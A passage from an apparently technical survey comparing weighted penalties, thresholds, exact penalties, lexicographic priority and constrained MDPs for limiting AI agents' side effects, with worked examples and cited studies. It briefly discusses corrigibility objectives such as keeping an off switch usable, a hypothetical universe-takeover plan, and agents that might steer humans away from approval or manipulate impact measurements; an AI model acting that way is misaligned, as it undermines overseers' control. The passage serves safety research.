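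Ramirez and colleagues add that a designer cannot easily check for this shape in advance, because finding the curve near the limit requires solving the constrained problem first. The comparison also assumes that the agent follows a single plan, whereas constrained MDPs let it choose among plans at random, which can fill such gaps on average.

### Which plans appear as the allowance grows

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, compared the two rules specifically for impact measures. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation. He wrote $u(a)$ for the utility of a plan $a$, which is its task score, and $I(a)$ for its impact, and used one positive number $R$ in both rules:

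$$\text{constrained: } \arg\max_{a:\, I(a) \le R} u(a) \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } \arg\max_{a}\; u(a) - \frac{I(a)}{R}.$$

The constrained rule uses $R$ as the threshold, while the scaled rule uses $1/R$ as the weight. The constrained rule breaks ties in favor of the plan with less impact. Under both rules, a larger $R$ lets the agent choose plans with more impact, so one can raise $R$ from near zero and list each plan the agent picks.

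His Lemma 3 states that every plan on the scaled list is also on the constrained list, in the same order. A plan that wins at some weight also wins when the threshold equals its impact, because any passing plan with more utility would have no more impact and so would have beaten the first plan at that weight too. The converse fails in the three-plan example, where the constrained list is stay, careful, fast and the scaled list is stay, fast.

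Theorem 4 gives the point at which a costlier plan overtakes a cheaper one under the scaled rule. If $a'$ has higher utility than $a$ and at least as much impact, the agent prefers $a'$ once

$$R > \frac{I(a') - I(a)}{u(a') - u(a)}.$$

The fast plan overtakes staying once $R$ passes 0.5 (a weight of 2). The careful plan would overtake staying only once $R$ passes $0.2/0.3$, or about 0.67, and by then the fast plan is already ahead.

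TurnTrout illustrated the theorem with odd jobs, using time in place of impact. Mowing a lawn earns \$20 in one hour, and a newspaper route earns \$45 in four. The route averages \$11.25 an hour, but someone who values an hour at \$10 should still mow the lawn, because the choice depends on the pay for the extra hours rather than the average rate. The route's three extra hours bring in only \$25 more, or about \$8.33 each.

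TurnTrout preferred the scaled rule, mainly because it tends to put catastrophic plans later in the list. Suppose a reasonable plan has a utility of 0.8 and an impact of 0.1, and a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 0.9. Under the constrained rule, the reasonable plan appears at $R = 0.1$ and the catastrophic one at $R = 0.9$, nine times higher. Under the scaled rule, they appear at $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ and $0.8/0.2 = 4$, 32 times higher. The scaled rule therefore gives a designer who raises $R$ in small steps a much wider margin to stop before the catastrophic plan appears. The post derives conditions that guarantee such a margin.

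This advantage depends on the catastrophe adding little utility. Suppose the fast plan in the first example is the catastrophe. A designer who slowly lowers the weight sees the agent go straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe, while a designer who slowly raises the threshold sees the careful plan first and can stop there. Lemma 3 implies that if no catastrophe comes before a plan on the constrained list, none comes before it on the scaled list, but this doesn't help if the plan is missing from the scaled list.

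### A plan with enormous utility

In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$. He wrote that the plan probably involved taking over the universe and that he didn't want the agent to run it, so he thought a constraint was better than a scaling factor. An agent with a weighted penalty would prefer doing nothing to this plan only if the weight were above $10^{950}$, while any threshold below $10^{50}$ would rule the plan out.

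TurnTrout replied that no such plan exists because utility is bounded between 0 and 1. He added that the weighted form is fine if his conditions for a margin hold. He said there were good theoretical reasons against constraints, besides the computational ones, but did not list them in the reply. He granted that the margin is simpler to state for a constraint.

The bound rules out Hobson's particular numbers, but how the designer imposes it matters. Suppose the designer divides every utility by $10^{1000}$. Hobson's plan then has a utility of 1, and an ordinary plan whose utility was 1 now has $10^{-1000}$. If the ordinary plan has an impact of 1, the agent prefers it to doing nothing only at weights below $10^{-1000}$, and at those weights it strongly prefers Hobson's plan to the ordinary one. The reply works only if utility levels off, so that an ordinary success already earns a good part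 of the maximum. TurnTrout's conditions require something like this, because they depend on how much utility the acceptable plans offer. A threshold does not, though it does require an impact measure that correctly assigns a large impact to Hobson's plan.

### Finding a weight by trial and error

The same dependence on scale causes trouble in ordinary cases. If a designer multiplies all three task scores in the first example by ten, an agent with a threshold makes the same choices, because only the order of the scores matters. Under a weighted penalty, the weight at which the agent switches from fast to stay rises from 2 to 20. Turner and colleagues proved that, in attainable utility preservation, multiplying the reward and the weight by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged. A weight that worked for one reward function is therefore no guide to the right weight for another unless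 the rewards are on the same scale.

In their 2019 experiments, the agent's behaviour varied with the weight. The default weight was 0.67 for attainable utility and 0.2 for relative reachability, the latter chosen to match earlier results with that measure. In a gridworld where the agent had to get past a crate, it caused the side effect when the weight was small. In the off-switch test, two weaker versions of the method left the switch alone only at weights above 1, where the agent never finishes its task. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. This was practical in their setting, where training took 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps.

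Trial and error costs more with larger models, because each new weight means another full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with the requirement that at most 50% of its connections stay active. They added the share of active connections to the training objective with a fixed penalty weight, tried one very low and one high value, and then repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale:

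| Training run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They stopped after seven runs because the last result, 50.5%, was within one percentage point of the target, though slightly over the limit. A constrained method can reach the target in one run, so the repeated training was unnecessary, and in their timings such a run took less than 2% longer. They also warn that removing more connections than necessary hurts performance, but this experiment shows little sign of it, since training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs.

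Fixed weights did more clearly worse in another of their experiments, where a simple classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, from 0 to 100, came within a percentage point of that target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of only 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training until the requirement holds hit the target at 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable fixed weight. The curve's shape may not be the problem here, but the useful range of weights is narrow and the designer does not know where it lies.

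### A limit that people can check

Ramirez and colleagues also make an argument about accountability that applies whatever the shape of the curve. A stated limit is a claim that is either true or false, so other people can check, report and dispute it, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight weakens the requirement just as much, but it can pass for routine tuning. A language model that should produce no unsafe responses may then produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, without anyone having stated that trade.

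The limit "option loss at most 0.1" depends on how option loss is defined. As in the five-state house, a developer could add unreachable states to the model and so allow the robot to break the vase without changing the threshold. The developer would therefore have to fix and publish the measure, the baseline and the list of options along with the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues still accept penalties for soft preferences, regularisers (terms that discourage needless complexity in a model), one objective among several, and proxy quantities with no clear threshold. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, though they note that penalties have the second problem too.

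Limiting option loss could be either a preference or a requirement. Option loss is a proxy for harm that the designer could not list, and nobody has shown that the world becomes unacceptable at 0.1 rather than 0.11, which favours a penalty. But an impact measure is meant to protect against a wrong task reward, and under a penalty a large enough wrong reward can still outweigh the damage. The limit is a preference for a designer who mostly trusts the reward and wants fewer side effects, but closer to a requirement for one who fears that the reward may be badly wrong, even if the exact number is partly arbitrary.

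### What a penalty does better

A penalty rewards the agent for reducing option loss at every level, while a threshold gives it no reason to reduce option loss further once a plan passes. Suppose one plan scores 1 with an option loss of 0.49, and another scores 0.99 with an option loss of 0.01. Both pass a threshold of 0.5, so the agent picks the first plan, which scores 0.01 more but has 49 times the option loss. A penalty with a weight above about 0.021 would make it pick the second plan. A designer can keep the threshold and add a small weighted penalty among the plans that pass, but this brings back some pressure to manipulate the measurement.

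Another advantage of a penalty is that performance degrades gradually. With a threshold of 0.2, a measurement error of 0.001 can determine whether the agent does the whole job or none of it. Under a penalty, the same error changes the net score by $0.001\lambda$, which matters only when two plans are nearly tied. The same problem with thresholds occurs in model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes how disturbances, estimation errors or a mismatch between the model and the machine can leave such a controller with no plan that meets its hard constraints. It then has no output and needs an auxiliary controller. If the designer turns the constraints into penalties on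 violations, the controller always produces an output.

A penalty also lets the agent accept slightly more option loss in exchange for a much higher task score. Suppose the fast plan had an option loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would still pick the careful plan, giving up 0.7 of task score because the fast plan was 0.01 over the threshold. Few people would choose that if they trusted the scores. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty with this kind of flexibility in mind, and they noted that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. But if the reward function is wrong, a bad plan can also get a high task score, and a penalty would let the agent accept more option loss for that plan too.

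### Charging only the excess

Some of these advantages are available without giving up the threshold. Instead of charging for all option loss, the designer can charge only for the part above $d$:

$$u(x) - \kappa \max\bigl(0,\; L(x) - d\bigr),$$

where $u(x)$ is the task score of plan $x$, $L(x)$ its option loss and $\kappa$ the weight on the excess. If $\kappa$ is large enough, the agent picks the same plan as under the pass-fail rule, and mathematicians then call the penalty exact. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

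In the three-plan example with $d = 0.2$, staying and the careful plan incur no charge and keep their scores of 0 and 0.3. The fast plan exceeds the threshold by 0.3 and scores $1 - 0.3\kappa$. At any $\kappa$ above about 2.33, the agent picks the careful plan, which no ordinary weight could make it do. The curve no longer has to be concave for the agent to choose this plan, because the charge bends at the threshold.

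With a finite number of plans, at least one of which passes, some finite weight is always enough. It has to exceed

$$\max_{x:\, L(x) > d} \frac{u(x) - u^*}{L(x) - d},$$

where $u^*$ is the best score among the plans that pass. This is the largest gain per unit of excess that any forbidden plan offers. It can be very large when a tempting plan lies just over the line. For the fast plan it is 2.33 at $d = 0.2$, 7 at $d = 0.4$ and 70 at $d = 0.49$. The designer also has to know the forbidden plans. If the agent discovers a new plan that scores 10 with an option loss of 0.21, then at $d = 0.2$ the weight must exceed $9.7/0.01 = 970$, and an agent with a weight of 100 would carry the plan out. A pass-fail rule rejects the plan without needing any such estimate, provided that the measurement is right.

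*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applies exact penalties to agents that learn a policy under a cost limit. Its first theorem is that a finite weight is enough if it is at least as large as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, roughly the rate at which a slightly looser limit would improve the result. But the proof assumes that the constrained solution is also the best one under an ordinary weighted penalty. That assumption fails in both the three-plan and cosine examples.

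In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.577. If the weight on the excess is also 0.577, the penalized objective at $x = \pi/2$ is $0.577 \times 0.5 = 0.289$. This is lower than the 0.866 at the correct solution, so the minimum still violates the limit. An exact penalty gives the correct solution only if the weight exceeds about 1.73, three times what one would expect from the theorem.

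A very large weight can also make a learning agent misjudge new policies. The algorithm evaluates each new policy using data it gathered with the previous one, and a second theorem by Zhang and colleagues shows that the worst-case error from this shortcut grows in proportion to the weight. In practice, their method produced average costs close to the limits. A simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 50 had an average cost of 46 and earned a reward of 254, compared with 190 to 232 for three other methods. On a task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, the average cost was 0.51, slightly over the limit of 0.5.

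Zhang and colleagues found that their results were stable across a wide range of weights. But Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue in *CSPO* that penalty methods in general need carefully tuned and often large weights, and that otherwise the agent is either too cautious or keeps violating the constraint. Although they were presenting a competing method, their claim is consistent with the arithmetic above, since the necessary weight depends on forbidden plans that the designer may not know.

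Learning error matters less when the agent has an accurate model and a planner. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) notes that a controller with a large enough penalty weight finds exactly the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. When none exists, the size of the weight still affects how well the solver performs.

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested weights between a small one and an exact one. Their controllers ran a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels and had to save energy while keeping the temperature within set bounds. The penalty covered only the violation, measured in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the bounds for one hour). At the lowest weights the controllers did not heat at all, and the violation totalled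 2,390 kelvin-hours over a two-week test. The MPC planner started heating somewhere between weights of 0.07 and 0.11. Energy use changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, and more slowly above that.

At a weight of 2, the planner used 2.16 kilowatt-hours per square metre and left 6.5 kelvin-hours of violation. At 1,000, which is above the level needed for exactness, it used 2.30 and left 4.3. It could not reach zero because a test could start with the house already outside the bounds and the system had no cooling, but with the penalty it still found a plan with close to the least possible violation. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour of violation took at most 0.003 extra kilowatt-hours per square metre, but between 2 and 1,000 it took 0.069. A designer who tries several weights can see where the extra energy starts to climb, while one who writes only "no violation"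 accepts the increase without seeing it.

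## Strict priority between the task and the side-effect measure

A designer can also rank the task and the side-effect measure instead of weighting them or setting a limit. Under strict priority, also called lexicographic order, the agent first finds the plans that do best on the more important objective, then chooses among them using the other objective.

In the example with three plans, an agent that puts option loss first stays where it is, because only staying has an option loss of 0. An agent that puts the task first picks the fast plan, because only that plan scores 1. Neither agent has a tie to break, so the less important objective has no effect. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) considered a strict order too rigid when, for example, a minimal risk would save a large cost. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, they therefore added slack to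 lexicographic MDPs, which are MDPs with ranked rewards. Slack is the amount by which the more important objective may fall short of its best attainable value.

With a suitable slack, the agent picks the careful plan under either order, but no fixed weight makes it do so. If option loss comes first with a slack of 0.2, staying and the careful plan qualify, and the careful plan scores higher on the task. If the task comes first with a slack of 0.7, the fast and careful plans qualify, and the careful plan has the lower option loss.

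### Slack compared with a fixed threshold

Suppose option loss comes first. Let $L^*$ be the smallest option loss of any available plan, $\sigma$ the slack and $d$ a fixed threshold. The two tests are

$$\text{slack: } L(x) \le L^* + \sigma \qquad\qquad \text{threshold: } L(x) \le d.$$

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference between slack and a threshold with a journey. A traveller with slack wants a route that takes at most 20% longer than the fastest one, while a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes. If the fastest route takes 40 minutes, the slack permits any route of up to 48 minutes, but no route meets the threshold. The best plan always passes a slack test, so the agent always has at least one permitted plan.

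For the same reason, slack limits how much more damage the agent does than necessary, but puts no fixed limit on the total. Suppose a pipe has burst and the baseline is the starting state, so the lowest option loss of any plan, including doing nothing, is 0.6. A slack of 0.2 then permits losses up to 0.8, while a threshold of 0.2 rules out every plan. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) cite as an advantage of strict priority that the designer need not know in advance what level of safety is attainable.

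Tercan and Prabhu study strict priority combined with a threshold, where the agent treats all values that meet the threshold as equally good. If the threshold is an option loss of $d$, the agent chooses the plan that does best on the task among those with a loss of at most $d$. If every plan's loss exceeds $d$, it picks the one with the smallest loss.

When the baseline is doing nothing and the agent can do nothing, $L^*$ is 0. A slack of 0.2 is then the same as a threshold of 0.2, and priority without slack is the same as a threshold of zero. In the five-state house with $\gamma_r = 0.9$, even stepping into the passage has an option loss of 0.038, so a robot under a zero threshold never leaves the hall. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the route through the passage has a loss of exactly 0, and the robot carries the box around the vase. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*,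 give a similar example, in which a path's risk is the share of it that lies in an unsafe area. Strict priority for safety and a threshold of zero select the same path around the area, while a penalty selects a shorter path through it.

Priority without slack also lets the lower objective matter only when plans tie exactly on the top one, and estimated values rarely tie. If an agent estimates the losses of two harmless plans as 0.0001 and 0.0002, it picks the first, however much more useful the second is. The learning algorithms of Skalse and colleagues therefore treat values within a small tolerance $\tau$ as equal. Their proof that the agent learns the right policy requires $\tau$ to be less than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which the designer generally can't know beforehand. With a larger tolerance, the top objective ends up at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below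 its best value, or $20\tau$ at $\gamma = 0.95$.

### The task first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the task strict priority over avoiding side effects. In their main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible, and the shortest route dirties a rug. If avoiding the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer some dirt. They chose strict priority because the task matters more in the settings they consider, and because the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug are measured in different units. They add that a weighted sum needs tuning and may not guarantee how well the agent does its task. They also reject an earlier approach by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent stops working if it cannot avoid side effects, because an owner may still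 want the job done with as few side effects as possible.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' method covers only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The effects must follow immediately and predictably from an action, and must not prevent the agent from finishing its task. They say that the objectives' order of priority may have to change for safety-critical effects. Their second objective is also narrower than an option-loss measure, because the agent learns a penalty for particular side effects from human feedback or exploration.

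The restriction to mild effects is necessary because putting the task first doesn't limit damage. Hobson imagines a plan with a utility of $10^{1000}$. With a slack of 15%, the agent may consider only plans with a utility of at least $0.85 \times 10^{1000}$, and every ordinary plan falls far below that.

Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the slack by solving the problem twice, once with all actions and once without any action that causes a side effect. The difference in task value is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 moves and the fastest route without side effects takes 23, that slack is three moves. If every route has side effects, the calculated slack is infinite and the user has to choose one. The agent uses all its slack even for a small reduction in side effects. In their illustration, a slack of 25% of the task value leaves a side-effect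 penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% avoids every side effect. An agent with the larger slack gives up the extra 25% of task value to remove that penalty, even if its owner would consider that a bad trade.

The lexicographic MDP divides the slack among individual decisions. For a total slack $\delta$, the agent may take any action $a$ in state $s$ that satisfies

$$\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta,$$

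where $Q(s,a)$ is the best discounted task reward that the agent can still collect after taking $a$. If it gives up the full $(1-\gamma)\delta$ at every step forever, the discounted total is $(1-\gamma)\delta\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \delta$, so the overall limit holds. But at $\gamma = 0.95$ each decision gets only a twentieth of the slack. Suppose the robot chooses between the short route and the clean one at a single fork, and the clean route costs exactly $\delta$. The robot would lose all of $\delta$ in one decision, so it may not take the clean route, although that route is within the total slack.

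Tercan and Prabhu make the related criticism that the slacks for which Wray and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges are generally too tight to express what users want, although looser ones may still work in practice. Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, add that the algorithm can do arbitrarily badly on an MDP designed to defeat it. For a strict order, they describe a procedure that first finds the best attainable value of the top objective, then optimises the next one while keeping the top objective at that value. A designer can add slack by subtracting $\delta$ from the required value. This slack applies to the whole policy, so it would let the robot take the clean route.

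Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method on box pushing and on a simulated driving task, with five versions of each on a 15-by-15 grid. Mild side effects had a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10. In the driving task, a fast move cost 1 and a slow move cost 2, but driving fast through a puddle splashed water, a severe side effect if a pedestrian was near. When the agent asked a person for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions, 500 answers were enough to reduce side effects substantially. The researchers then gave agents between 40% and 100% of the calculated slack. Side effects tended to decrease as the slack grew, while task cost changed little. The calculated slack was typically no more than 15% of the expected task cost, so they used 15% in box-pushing problems where some side effects were unavoidable.

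They also compared their agents with one that used a fixed penalty based on relative reachability. They tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.8, which did best in training. With a learned model of the side effects, this agent did poorly regardless of how much feedback it had received. With a perfect model, it sometimes did about as well as an agent that knew all the side effects in advance. The researchers had to adapt relative reachability to their setting, so these results are weak evidence about the original measure. They do suggest that errors in the learned model hurt the fixed-penalty agent more than the others.

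In another experiment, a person disapproved of actions that caused side effects, and the agent looked for a new policy without those actions. If that policy exceeded the slack, the agent kept its original policy. In box pushing with zero slack, feedback did not reduce side effects, partly for this reason and partly because the agent's description of the room left out relevant details. Changing the room worked better. After seeing at most five runs, a simulated designer could pick a change, such as covering the rug, that avoided the side effects without altering the agent's route.

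### Low impact first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact above the task. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives an AI assistant five objectives, in descending order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task.

The basic result concerns a game with one round. The assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It can't observe the full state, so it has a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each possible state. The impact term adapts attainable utility preservation to such beliefs:

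$$\text{Impact} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl|\,m_i(b') - m_i(b)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $m_i(b)$ is the expected value, under belief $b$, of the $i$-th of $k$ auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1, and $b'$ is the belief the assistant predicts after the move and the human's reply. One auxiliary utility might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If a move lowers the probability of a working switch from 0.9 to 0.7, and the only other auxiliary utility stays the same, the impact is 0.1. The baseline is an imaginary no-op that leaves the world unchanged. This is enough for one round, but over a longer period the agent would be penalised for changes it didn't cause, which would bring back the sushi problem.

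Nayebi implements the ranking as a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$ far enough apart that a gain on a less important objective can't make up for a loss on a more important one. For impact and the task, the condition is

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where the task utility lies between $-B$ and $B$. A different choice can change the task utility by at most $2B$, which contributes $2B\alpha_5$ to the sum. Removing an impact of size $|c|$ contributes $|c|\,\alpha_4$, and this must be larger for every non-zero impact that can occur.

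$c_{\min}$ must therefore be the non-zero penalty closest to zero. Nayebi calls it the "smallest negative value", which a reader could take to mean the most negative one, but then the proof fails. If $B = 1$ and the most negative penalty is $-1$, the weights $\alpha_4 = 3$ and $\alpha_5 = 1$ would meet the condition. An impact of 0.1 would then carry a weighted penalty of only 0.3, which a task gain of up to 2 could outweigh.

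With $B = 1$ and a smallest non-zero impact of 0.1, the impact weight must be more than 20 times the task weight. At 0.01 it must be more than 200 times, and the required ratio grows without bound as the smallest impact approaches zero. Nayebi assumes that the impact can take only finitely many values, which guarantees a smallest non-zero impact, but it may be tiny. With 1,000 auxiliary utilities that are each 0 or 1, the certain loss of one has an impact of 0.001, which requires a ratio above 2,000, and an uncertain loss can have an even smaller impact. A planner that compares the objectives one after another doesn't need these weights.

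According to the theorem, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and has zero impact. The proof assumes that some truthful message with zero impact is available. But the impact also depends on the human's reply, and approval can increase it if the approved action changes an auxiliary utility. Since low impact outranks the task, the assistant could then prefer truthful messages that make approval less likely. Nayebi's ranking has no slack, so it runs into the same difficulty as a zero threshold.

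Raising the impact weight also raises the amount at stake in later rounds. Nayebi finds that a high enough impact weight exists only if the discount factor is below $|c_{\min}|/(2+|c_{\min}|)$. That limit is one third when the smallest impact is 1 and about 0.048 when it is 0.1, which would make the agent give little weight to anything after its next step. The actual limit is even lower, about 0.012 instead of 0.048, because the three higher weights must exceed the impact weight and also add to the later stakes. For larger discount factors, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards. The designer still has to set the gaps between the weights by hand, and automatic adjustment is left to future work.

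### When a penalty gives the same choice

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also puts the constraint before the task, but its constraint concerns harm to people rather than loss of options. In a small simulated world, an agent has its own task, and people sometimes ask it for water. A learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable its consequences are for the people affected. The agent may take only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring actions if none reach 0.5. It then chooses among the permitted actions according to its own reward.

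Proposition 1 of the paper shows when a penalty would achieve the same result. It assumes a fixed set of permitted actions and lets each action's value to the agent vary independently. If these values can be arbitrarily large, subtracting a fixed penalty $c$ from forbidden actions isn't enough. In a simple version of the water example, helping is worth 3, and a penalty of 1,000 fails once the agent's own task is worth more than 1,003. Multiplying the value of forbidden actions by a small positive factor also fails. If permitted actions keep their original values, the only solution is to give every forbidden action a value of $-\infty$, which is the same as removing it.

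If all values lie between $-M$ and $M$, a fixed penalty $c$ on every forbidden action is guaranteed to work exactly when $c > 2M$. In the worst case, the best permitted action is worth $-M$ and a forbidden one is worth $M$, so the agent makes the right choice only if $M - c < -M$. Nayebi's condition contains the same factor of two, but it also divides by the smallest impact because the penalty there is proportional to the impact. With values between $-1$ and $1$, a fixed penalty of 2.01 therefore deters even the slightest violation, while a proportional one needs a weight above 20 if the smallest impact is 0.1. An exact penalty on the excess over a threshold also needs a large weight when a forbidden plan is just above the threshold.

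The paper also handles unlimited values without an infinite penalty. It replaces a forbidden action's value $t$ with $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a permitted action's value with $1 + s(t)$, which lies between 1 and 2. Every permitted action then scores higher than every forbidden one, and the permitted actions keep their order. In ordinary computer arithmetic, however, the scores of a forbidden action with value 40 and a permitted one with value $-40$ both round to 1. Removing forbidden actions from the list avoids this problem.

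### Preferences that need a strict order

A single numerical reward can represent any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms concern choices between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. One axiom, continuity, requires that if someone ranks lottery $p$ above $q$ and $q$ above $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, representing preferences may require a list of numbers, where each number matters only if all earlier ones are tied.

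Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If the preferences are otherwise well behaved, exactly two numbers are needed to represent them. The agent first minimises the probability of the bad outcome and then maximises the expected reward from the other outcomes.

Someone who gives preventing house fires strict priority over housework would rather have a robot that does nothing than one that does all the housework with a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting a fire. If every plan carries some risk, the agent must take the plan with the lowest risk, even if another is only slightly riskier and far more useful. Few people would give the same priority to protecting a vase. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other,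 and that such cases may be less common in practice.

A threshold above zero expresses a different preference, which can also violate the axiom of independence. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. Suppose the limit on expected option loss is 0.1. A useful plan with a loss of 0.2 fails, so a less useful plan with no loss is preferred. If each plan is instead carried out only when a fair coin lands heads, and the agent otherwise does nothing, the useful plan's expected loss falls to 0.1, so it passes and is preferred.

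Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP with discount factors below 1 always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. In a constrained MDP, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

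## Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs to the reward of an ordinary MDP. The agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost under a bound. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), and most research on safe reinforcement learning starts from this model. With one cost function $c$ and a bound $B$, the problem is

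$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le B.$$

If $c$ measures option loss, the constraint sets a threshold on the average loss over everything that can vary between runs, including the agent's own random choices. An agent can stay under this threshold while doing a lot of damage in some runs.

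### The linear program

Policies are awkward to optimise directly, because a different action in one state changes how often the agent visits all the others. The usual solution is to choose the visits instead. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Each visit earns $r(s,a)$, so the expected total reward is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. The expected total cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. The visits also have to add up, because the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, the whole problem becomes

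$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le B.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program because it maximises a linear function under linear constraints, so standard software can solve it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why solving it also solves the original problem. Every solution $x$ is the occupancy measure of a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. Any policy that also depends on earlier states and actions has the same occupancy measure as some policy of this form, so memory gives no advantage when the constraint limits an expected total.

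In the five-state house, every run ends, so there is no discounting. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot takes the corridor and $q$ the probability that it takes the passage. In the remaining runs it stays in the hall. With the earlier rewards and option losses, the program is to maximise $9p + 8q$ subject to $p + q \le 1$ and $0.542p + 0.094q \le B$. At $B = 0.2$, the solution is $p \approx 0.24$ and $q \approx 0.76$. The robot therefore breaks the vase in about 24% of runs, although a harmless route is always available. A pass-fail rule with a threshold of 0.2 on the total loss would make it take the passage every time.

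### Option loss as the cost

The program needs a cost for each state and action, and whether option loss provides one depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state and every run starts in the same place, each state has a fixed option loss, and the cost of an action is the expected option loss of the next state. The stepwise inaction baseline also works, because the designer can use the current state alone to compute the results of acting and of doing nothing. The penalty in attainable utility preservation already has the form of a cost $c(s,a)$.

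The ordinary inaction baseline, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted, does not fit directly into a constrained Markov decision process. It depends on how much time has passed and on chance events along the way, and the agent's current state may not record either. The designer has to expand the model so that each state is a pair of the actual and baseline states. A model with 1,000 states may then need up to a million pairs.

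The designer also has to decide which chance events the two worlds share. Suppose the customer at the sushi belt eats the dish with probability one half, whatever the robot does. If the model draws separate random numbers for the actual and imaginary customers, then in a quarter of runs only the actual customer eats the dish, and the robot incurs a cost for a loss it did not cause. Using the same random number for both customers prevents this. An MDP's transition probabilities do not specify which chance events are shared, so the world model has to include that information.

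Adding up costs can also count the same damage repeatedly. With the starting-state baseline, a vase that stays broken adds 0.542 to the total cost on every step, or about 10.8 over twenty steps. A designer who cares about the loss that remains at the end should count it only on the last step. With the stepwise baseline, the broken vase adds to the total only once.

### Why a limit on the average is not a pass-fail rule

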